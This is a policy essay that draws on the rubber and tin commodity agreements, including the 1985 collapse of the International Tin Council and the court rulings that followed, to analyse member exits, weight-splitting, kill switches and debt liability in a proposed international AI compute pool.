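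Sudden shocks more often lead members to act on old grievances than give them new reasons to leave. The Asian crisis set off the rubber departures, but members had already quarreled over the price band for more than a decade. The United Nations text of the treaty has an article on exchange-rate changes, so its drafters had foreseen this type of shock, if not its size. Indonesia left OPEC after a slow decline in its oil production, and the UAE left after years of argument.

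Whether one exit leads to others seems to depend on which benefits the leaver can keep without contributing. Thailand and Malaysia would have gained from a price that Indonesia and the importers paid to support, and a country that leaves an oil quota can sell more at the price the others defend. But before 2026, departures from OPEC did not set off a rush of others. Iraq's threats to leave came while the United States was pressing members to quit, so the UAE's example may not have caused them. Departures did not spread at CERN, Airbus or ITER either. Finke notes that the United States has used the Paris climate agreement's exit clause twice and no other country has followed.

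A compute pool can prevent this free riding by closing a leaver's account, but each departure still raises costs for the remaining members. A limit on training is more vulnerable to departures than a pool is, because any leaver that resumes large training runs gives the others a reason to do the same.

### What a departing country could take from an AI project

If the United States led a pool, it would have the best laboratories, host much of the hardware and pay the most. In a pool of middle powers, each of these could be true of a different country.

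| Member | Why it might leave | What it takes | What the others keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| The one with the strongest laboratories | It teaches the others more than it learns | Its researchers and their knowledge, perhaps a copy of the model | Data centers, money and their own copy |
| The one that hosts the data centers | Local opposition, or a crisis in which it wants the machines | The chips on its soil | Researchers, money and any stored copies of the model |
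| The one that pays most | An election or a budget crisis | Its future payments | Everything already built |

The member that pays the most is the most likely to leave first. Spain and Yugoslavia left CERN for financial reasons, as did several of the countries that left OPEC, and a country can stop paying faster than it can build its own laboratory. The remaining members would have to cover the missing payments, but they would keep everything they already have.

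The strongest laboratory resembles the UAE. It can do well alone, and each improvement in its own models makes the pool less useful to it. Its government would probably bargain before leaving, as the UAE did. The other members could offer it a larger share of the profits, which quota agreements had no way to do. The pool might also keep some of its people. Hawker Siddeley went on building Airbus wings after Britain withdrew, and a company could likewise continue under contract unless its government forbade it.

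A host has the best reasons to stay, since it gets the jobs and the power plants, but its departure would be the hardest to absorb. Finke reports that the fastest planned schedule for a one-gigawatt data center is 12 months. If a pool loses half its chips and its needs grow 2.4-fold in the year it takes to replace them, it will end that year with about a fifth of the computing it needs. The host would also fall behind just as quickly if it received no new chips.

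A departing member can copy the model's weights, the file of its trained parameters. In a scheme for sharing computing capacity, the main loss is still that member's future payments, because the model is outdated within months. But in a project meant to keep the strongest model under joint control, a single stolen copy could defeat the purpose.

### Split weights, kill switches and forfeited equity

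Forethought's plan divides the model among nine founders, six of whom must agree to unlock it. A founder who left would hold a useless fragment, and the other eight could still open the model. After three departures the remaining six would have to be unanimous, and after a fourth the remaining five could not open it, unless the members had divided it again in the meantime. In general, if *t* of *n* holders must agree, any *t* of them can take the model together, and any *n* − *t* + 1 can stop the others from opening it. Raising the threshold makes theft by a faction harder but blackmail by a small group easier.

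Splitting protects a stored model better than a running one. Chips need the model in usable form to run it, and half of the project's chips would be in the United States. If American officials could read the memory of those machines, they would not need the other founders' fragments. Forethought makes the scheme conditional on technical feasibility, and protecting a running model is the hardest part. Even if the protection worked perfectly, American engineers would keep their knowledge and could train a replacement with less computing than the original took.

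The kill switches address that weakness by letting the other founders' leaders shut down the data centers if the United States seized them. The leaders would have to act within hours, before the United States found and disabled the switches on its territory. Forethought does not say whether one leader could act alone. If one could, and each of nine governments had a 2 percent chance a year of using its switch recklessly or losing control of it, the chance of a wrongful shutdown would be 17 percent a year. Requiring three leaders to act together would reduce that risk but give the United States more time to disable the switches. I expect governments would more readily accept a switch that turns the machines off for a few days than one that destroys them.

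No published proposal appears to detail how a departing member would forfeit its equity, though Leicht would restrict early withdrawals. The rubber agreement suggests that such a penalty can be too small to matter. At 70 US cents a kilo, the final stock was worth about $98 million, of which Thailand's share was perhaps $17 million. Thailand produced about 2.2 million tonnes a year, so a price rise of 10 cents a kilo would have brought its growers $220 million a year. Forfeiture would work best on a member tempted to leave a successful project. It is most needed when a project is falling behind, but equity in the project is then worth little.

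### Easy exit and willingness to join

Strict exit terms may deter countries from joining, especially if governments' views of AI's risks and benefits change faster than their views on other matters, as Finke expects. Intelsat's members could leave on three months' notice, but few did, so easy exit does not by itself cause most members to leave.

His survey also shows the weakness of the usual wording, which lets a country leave over "extraordinary events" but also lets that country judge whether the events qualify. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the nuclear non-proliferation treaty in 1993, reversed it, and withdrew again in 2003. The United States still treats it as bound. A treaty with no exit clause, like Forethought's draft, would lead to worse disputes. A founder could invoke Article 62 of the Vienna Convention, which allows withdrawal after a fundamental and unforeseen change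 of circumstances, but only under narrow conditions. Finke thinks the most likely such change is an outsider gaining a realistic chance of overtaking the members.

Fixed terms let every member leave at the same time, but an agreement can expire before its successor takes effect. The rubber agreement lapsed for 14 months in 1987–88 and for 13 months in 1996–97 while governments ratified its successor, and the manager could not buy during either gap. In 1995, the importers that had signed by the deadline accounted for less than 49 percent of imports, but the treaty required 75 percent. If a compute pool could not buy chips for 14 months, the leaders' training runs would grow almost threefold in that time. A pool with a fixed term would need to negotiate its renewal at least two years early, or keep the old rules in force until the new ones took effect.

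The notice period could instead depend on what a member holds. A country that only contributes money could leave at the end of a budget year, once it had paid what it owed on contracts signed before it gave notice. A country with a leading laboratory could leave as quickly, provided the others kept a complete copy of the shared model and the records needed to continue training it. A host would have to give at least a year's notice, because a replacement site takes that long to build, and let the others use or remove their chips in the meantime. Governments would probably accept the terms for payers without much argument. The terms for hosts would be harder to enforce, because a host that broke them would have the chips on its own territory, and the other members could do little beyond cutting off its access to new ones.

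## Insolvency: the tin council and the debts of a compute pool

A country that withdraws from a compute pool can leave part of a loan unpaid. Who then has to pay depends on whether the pool itself borrowed the money and what its members promised the lenders. Most of the AI proposals leave these questions open. The worst case on record is the International Tin Council, which ran the tin agreement's buffer stock. It stopped trading in October 1985 with debts of about £900 million. Its member governments denied that they owed the money, and the English courts agreed.

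### From a cash fund to a fund on credit

At first the council could not borrow. Members supplied the stock in tin or cash, and in 1958 the manager spent the last of the money defending the floor price and had to stop buying. The lawyer Ian Mallory (1990) notes in *Conduct Unbecoming* that this did not make the council insolvent, because it had no bank loans and still owned its tin.

The council could borrow against the tin in its warehouses under a clause that Lord Oliver quoted from the second agreement, of 1960. The clause freed importing countries from any obligation for such loans, and no member could become liable for any other kind of loan without its consent. Lord Oliver quoted it in *Australia & New Zealand Banking Group Ltd., et al. v. Australia* (1989), the House of Lords judgment that settled who owed the council's debts. Mallory instead dates the power to borrow to the third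 agreement, concluded in 1965.

The sixth agreement, which began in July 1982, relied much more on credit. Its text in the United Nations Treaty Series provided for a stock of 50,000 tonnes. Governments would pay for 30,000 tonnes, and the council would borrow to buy the other 20,000. The United States, which accounted for 27 percent of consumption in the treaty's tables, stayed out, objecting that the agreement was turning into a producers' cartel. Bolivia, which accounted for 16 percent of production, stayed out because it decided that the agreement did not serve its interests. Without them, the treaty missed the thresholds for entering into force, and the remaining governments applied it provisionally among themselves.

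The governments' initial contributions were worth 19,666 tonnes of tin at £7,084 a tonne, or about £139 million, according to Hansard (1985), the record of British parliamentary debates. This was a third less tin than they were supposed to finance. The council did not change the amount it planned to borrow, so about half of the stock was now financed with debt.

The new treaty kept the power to borrow but dropped the sentence about who was liable. When the agreement ended, the manager was to repay the loans, selling tin if necessary, and then divide what was left among the members. If the stock had lost value, each member would get back less than it had put in. The drafters wrote no rule for a loss larger than the members' contributions. They did require the members to make an extra payment to cover the claims of unpaid staff, but they apparently hadn't thought about debts to banks.

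### Buying tin with borrowed pounds

The agreement began in the worst recession in fifty years. In 1981 the world consumed only 85 percent of the tin it produced. The Malaysian government was secretly buying tin to push up the price. It admitted this in 1986, after losing millions of dollars. The high price encouraged mines to keep producing, and the council raised its price band in late 1981. When the secret buying ended, the council had to defend the new floor itself. Its manager bought 51,665 tonnes in 1982, more than the whole planned stock.

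The council also limited exports from April 1982. Its members cut theirs by almost 40 percent for three years, and outsiders took much of the market they gave up. Brazil, which had the cheapest mines in the world, raised its exports by more than half in 1984, to 14,278 tonnes, over 10 percent of the world total. Smugglers in Southeast Asia sold a similar amount that year. By Mallory's figures, the members' share of world tin production fell from 74 percent in 1980 to 52 percent in 1984. Coffee exporters also lost ground to cheap sales outside their quotas, but no common fund had to buy up the surplus with borrowed money.

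Exchange rates made the tin more expensive to buy. Since 1972 the council had set its price band in Malaysian ringgit, but it traded in London and borrowed mainly in pounds. The ringgit followed the US dollar, which rose sharply against the pound. The floor price was worth about £7,000 a tonne in July 1982 and over £10,000 in early 1985, so the manager needed over 40 percent more pounds to buy a tonne.

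The pound's recovery in the spring of 1985 also hurt the council. Tin was now cheaper in pounds, but the council had no cash left to buy it. The tin it had pledged to its banks had also lost value, while its debts in pounds stayed the same. The banks had required tin worth 125 percent of what they lent, so a 20 percent fall in the price would use up their margin of safety. Many asked for more tin and hesitated to lend more money.

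The manager had also been buying tin for delivery months later, which tied up metal for much less cash than buying it outright. These purchases held up the price, which raised the value of the tin already in stock and made the council look sound enough to buy more. Mallory calls this a virtual pyramid scheme, but he thinks the council could have traded futures prudently if anyone had limited and monitored the trading.

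### Warnings to a deadlocked council

The member governments did not know how much the council owed. Traders could have profited from knowing the manager's plans, so the council kept the plans confidential and sent members edited quarterly reports that were months out of date. Britain and the European Community tried to improve these reports in 1983, but the members could not agree on changes.

The treaty also required the manager to keep buying at the floor price unless the council instructed otherwise. The council's executive chairman could suspend buying between meetings but then had to call the members together within 14 days. If they reached no decision, buying resumed.

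Canada wanted to lower the floor, but Malaysia, the largest producer, refused. Mallory writes that a change needed two thirds of the votes in each bloc, so Malaysia could block it alone. The treaty's articles, however, seem to require only a simple majority in each bloc. Under that rule, Malaysia would have needed an ally such as Thailand or Indonesia, because the production shares printed in the treaty would have given it about 420 of the producers' 1,000 votes. In March 1985 the council compromised by letting the manager trade below the floor without lowering it.

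In February 1984 the Bank of England told the London Metal Exchange, where the tin council traded, not to assume that any government would step in if the council's manager ran out of money. A few brokers stopped dealing with the council. In May 1985 the executive chairman warned the members that if the price collapsed, the council would be unable to cover its debts by selling tin. The remainder, he wrote, "would have to be met by Members of the Council". In June the British government told the exchange that a British guarantee was very unlikely, but neither the government nor the Bank of England warned the commercial banks.

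The banks were partly to blame for their own ignorance. They later argued that they thought they were lending to governments. Mallory finds this disingenuous, because banks do not usually demand collateral worth more than the loan from the most creditworthy states. When the council stopped paying, the banks also immediately asked its members for guarantees, which they would not have needed if the governments already owed the money.

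### The stop and the failed rescue

In September 1985 the buffer stock manager asked the members for more money, and the producing countries began to plan a payment of £60 million. One of them offered an early installment in October but never paid it. The banks then froze the council's credit. On October 24 the executive chairman stopped the buying on his own initiative, according to a government statement to Parliament in Hansard, and the exchange suspended trading in tin.

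The council's auditors put its gross debts at £897 million, a third owed to 16 financial institutions and the rest to metal brokers. It held or had agreed to buy about 120,000 tonnes of tin, equal to eight months of world consumption and more than twice the treaty limit. Each £1,000 fall in the price per tonne cost the council about £121 million, nearly as much as its members had paid in.

The banks first offered to lend £550 million more if the member governments guaranteed the council's debts. When they refused, the banks proposed a new company that would take over the tin and sell it over three years. Governments would invest £200 million, the brokers £50 million and the banks £20 million. The plan limited what each government could lose and did not require any of them to admit liability. Most members eventually gave conditional support to a revised version.

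Indonesia and Thailand rejected the rescue plan on March 6, 1986. Indonesia objected that its £15 million share was more than it would gain. Its oil income was falling, and Mallory thinks Indonesia also disliked that the plan ended the buffer stock and mainly helped the creditors. The British trade minister, Alan Clark, told Parliament the next day that Britain had offered far more than the 4 percent of the costs it was bound to pay, but would not take over the debts alone (Hansard 1986).

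The price of tin fell below £4,000 a tonne that month. During 1986 Malaysia closed 30 percent of its mines and Thailand closed 40 percent. The closures eliminated 13,500 jobs. Bolivia, though not a member, laid off more than 20,000 miners. One London broker went bankrupt and six others withdrew from trading on the exchange floor.

### Why the members did not owe the money

A 1972 British order protected the council from lawsuits unless it had waived that protection or a creditor was enforcing an arbitration award. The first few creditors to get around this protection took most of the tin that the council had not already pledged. The others sued the member governments.

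The creditors made four arguments. The first was that "International Tin Council" was only a name under which the governments traded. The second was that even if the council was a separate legal person, its members had to cover its debts, as the partners in a Scottish firm do. The third was that international law makes states responsible for the debts of an organization they set up, unless its treaty clearly excludes this. The fourth was that the council had signed its contracts as the governments' agent.

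In 1988 the Court of Appeal decided *J.H. Rayner (Mincing Lane) Ltd. v. Department of Trade and Industry* against the tin council's creditors by two judges to one, so the member states did not have to pay. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, later reached the same result unanimously. A 1972 order had given the council the legal capacities of a company, so it could sign contracts in its own name, and in English law only the parties to a contract owe anything under it. The judges found no generally accepted rule of international law that would change this. Some treaties expressly excluded members' liability for an organization's debts, but many others did not mention it, and Lord Oliver thought nothing useful could be inferred from the difference.

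The judges also held that English courts cannot enforce a treaty unless Parliament has made it part of English law. Lord Oliver concluded that even if the tin treaty had expressly promised that the members would cover all the council's debts, the creditors could not have relied on that promise in an English court without an act of Parliament.

Lord Templeman also objected that if the courts made each member liable for the whole debt, every creditor would collect it from Britain, the one member against which an English judgment was fully effective. Britain would then have to ask the other governments for their shares, which no English court could make them pay.

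Lord Griffiths, another of the judges, agreed with the result but thought the creditors had suffered "a grave injustice". He believed that in 1944, when Parliament first passed laws for such bodies, ministers would have called it unthinkable for governments to let one default. He urged the members to pay in proportion to their contributions to the stock. The ruling binds only British courts, and judges elsewhere might decide differently. A New York court had already refused to recognize the council's British immunity.

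### What the creditors recovered

The members settled in December 1989 for £182.5 million, payable in March 1990. Hansard (1990) puts the British contribution at no more than £31.79 million, about 17 percent of the total. Britain and Japan had agreed to pay more than their shares to close the gap between the two sides. The creditors had claimed £513 million and recovered a little over a third of it, although Mallory says they recovered about 40 percent.

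Governments had therefore saved very little by refusing the banks' plan four years earlier. Under that plan, they would have invested £200 million and might have recovered some of it by selling the tin.

Because members were protected from the council's debts, it had also been easier for them to let the buying continue. One estimate from early 1985 put the council's transfers to tin producers over the previous year at £500 million. When the scheme failed, banks and brokers bore almost £300 million of the cost. The House of Lords' ruling gives future lenders a reason to be more careful and lets governments decide in advance how much they are willing to lose. The rubber agreement soon added a clause limiting each member's liability to its contributions.

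The tin market recovered without the council. Seven producing countries formed their own association and cut exports from March 1987, with some cooperation from Brazil and China. By mid-1989 they had cleared most of the surplus, though the price fell again later that year. They used quotas, took on no common debt, and shared a limited purpose.

### A loan against AI chips

Suppose a compute pool buys AI chips for $10 billion. Members pay $4 billion from their budgets, and the pool borrows the other $6 billion and repays it in five equal yearly installments of $1.2 billion. The chips lose 35 percent of their resale value each year. One member, which pays a quarter of every installment, leaves after the first year, and the others keep paying only their own shares. The table leaves out interest and gives amounts in billions of dollars.

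| End of year | Value of the chips | Debt if everyone pays | Debt after the departure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.5 | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| 2 | 4.2 | 3.6 | 3.9 |
| 3 | 2.7 | 2.4 | 3.0 |
| 4 | 1.8 | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| 5 | 1.2 | 0 | 1.2 |

If everyone pays, the chips are always worth more than the debt. After the departure, the pool owes $3.0 billion at the end of the third year against chips worth $2.7 billion, so lenders who sold the chips then would not get all their money back.

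The 35 percent rate is an assumption, and the result depends on it. If every member pays, the loan stays covered as long as the chips lose less than about 38 percent of their value a year. After the departure, that limit falls to about 32 percent. Big cloud companies write off their servers over five or six years, which implies slower losses at first. Chips can even gain value for a while, as when the rent for Nvidia's Blackwell chips doubled within months. But a new generation of chips could make the old ones lose value faster than any of these rates.

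The pool can protect itself cheaply against one departure. If it borrowed $5 billion instead of $6 billion, the chips would still be worth enough to cover the debt in every year after the member paying a quarter left. Repaying $6 billion over three years would have the same effect, but members would have to pay $2 billion a year. The remaining members could also take over the missing payments. Three members with equal shares would each pay $400 million a year instead of $300 million.

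Unlike a buffer stock of tin, which only cost money to store, chips can earn money while the pool owns them. If each chip cost $40,000 including its share of the servers, the departing member's quarter would be 62,500 chips. If customers rented them 70 percent of the time, a price of about 80 cents per chip per hour would replace the missing $300 million a year, before electricity and staff costs. An H100 chip rented for roughly $2 an hour in 2025.

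A forced sale of the pool's chips would also be easier than selling the tin council's stock, which was so large that the prospect of its sale depressed the world price. Chips worth $10 billion would equal about 1.5 percent of what the biggest American technology companies are spending on computing in 2026. But lenders would be most likely to seize the chips after a general slump in AI, when many others would be selling. Buyers might also need American permission to move the chips to another country. If the departing member were the host, the lenders' collateral would be on its territory.

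### Who owes what in AI finance

Private companies that borrow for AI data centers usually settle these questions in their loan contracts. CoreWeave, an American company that rents out computing power, borrowed $2.3 billion in 2023 and $7.5 billion in 2024 against its Nvidia chips. It repays the loans with income from long-term customer contracts, so lenders look at the customers' finances as well as the chips' resale value.

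Loans for buildings can run longer than loans for chips. In 2025 Meta and the investment firm Blue Owl formed a joint venture to build a data center campus in Louisiana for about $27 billion, financed mostly with debt. Meta rents the campus on initial four-year leases that it can renew. If it leaves early and the site has lost too much value, it must compensate the venture up to a fixed limit. Investors therefore knew roughly what Meta's departure would cost them before they lent the money. A compute pool could ask the same of each member, with a limit that falls as the pool repays its loan.

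The founding regulation of EuroHPC, the European supercomputer pool, makes the body solely responsible for its obligations and limits members' liability for its debts to their contributions toward administrative costs. A bank that lent to EuroHPC could not collect from Germany or France. This has mattered little so far because public budgets pay for the machines, but it could matter more for the planned gigafactories, which are meant to bring in private investors.

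The tin case shows how much depends on the wording. In the example above, the departing member leaves $1.2 billion of installments unpaid, and the lenders' position would differ under each of these rules.

| Rule | Whom the lenders can pursue | Cost to the members that stay |
|---|---|---|
| No clause, as in the last tin treaty | The pool and its chips, if courts follow the House of Lords | None by law, but creditors may sue them for years |
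| Liability limited to contributions | The pool and its chips | Higher interest from the start |
| Each member guarantees its own share | The member that left | None, if it pays |
| Each member guarantees the whole loan | Any member | They pay first and then try to recover the money |
| Each government borrows for itself, as Belfield expects | The departing government's own lenders bear the risk | No share of its debt, but they lose its future payments |

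For a pool of middle powers, it seems best for each member to guarantee only its own share of the debts. Lenders would know what they could collect from each government, and no small member would risk paying for a large one. But a promise in the pool's treaty might not be enough. After the tin ruling, a careful lender would want each government to sign a separate guarantee directly with the lender, under the law of a country whose courts would enforce it.

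### Borrowing rules for a pool

A limit on borrowing has to cover every commitment to pay. The tin treaty allowed a stock of 50,000 tonnes, but the manager went far past that by buying tin for later delivery and holding tin in the names of banks and brokers. A compute pool could exceed its limit in the same way by signing long leases on data centers, ordering the next generation of chips or promising to pay for electricity whether it used it or not. Members should count these commitments toward the limit, because the pool would owe the money even if it never took out a loan.

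A compute pool should be able to provide prompt accounts more easily than the tin council could. The council kept its positions secret partly because speculators could have traded against it. A pool that is not trying to move a price has little reason to hide its finances from its members, even if it has to protect its models and security arrangements. It could report its debts and the resale value of its chips every month.

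The pool's rules should also stop new spending when members deadlock. Under Belfield's plan, governments would decide every year or two whether to pay for another cluster, so the project would not grow if they disagreed. The tin treaty let spending continue during a deadlock. A pool that stops spending may miss a generation of chips and fall behind, but its members can reverse that decision more easily than they can repay a debt.

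Exchange rates would matter for any pool outside the United States. Suppose European members promise €10 billion for American chips when a euro buys $1.20. If the euro buys only $1.00 when the chips arrive, their €10 billion pays for $10 billion of chips instead of $12 billion. Members could make their promises in dollars or fix the exchange rate in advance with a bank.

The tin council was defending a floor price, so it had to buy most when the market was weakest, and its debts grew as the value of its tin fell. This was the most dangerous part of the scheme, and it has no exact counterpart in a pool that only adds computing power, because such a pool has no price to defend and can stop buying chips in a slump.

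But a promise to stay at the frontier would bring back some of that danger. If training costs at the frontier grow 2.4-fold a year, a pool that spent $1 billion on training in its first year would need almost $14 billion in its fourth. Its members might be tempted to borrow the difference against aging chips, just as their interest in the project was fading. A pool that promised a fixed budget for five years could fall behind the leading models, but its members would know at the start how much they could lose.
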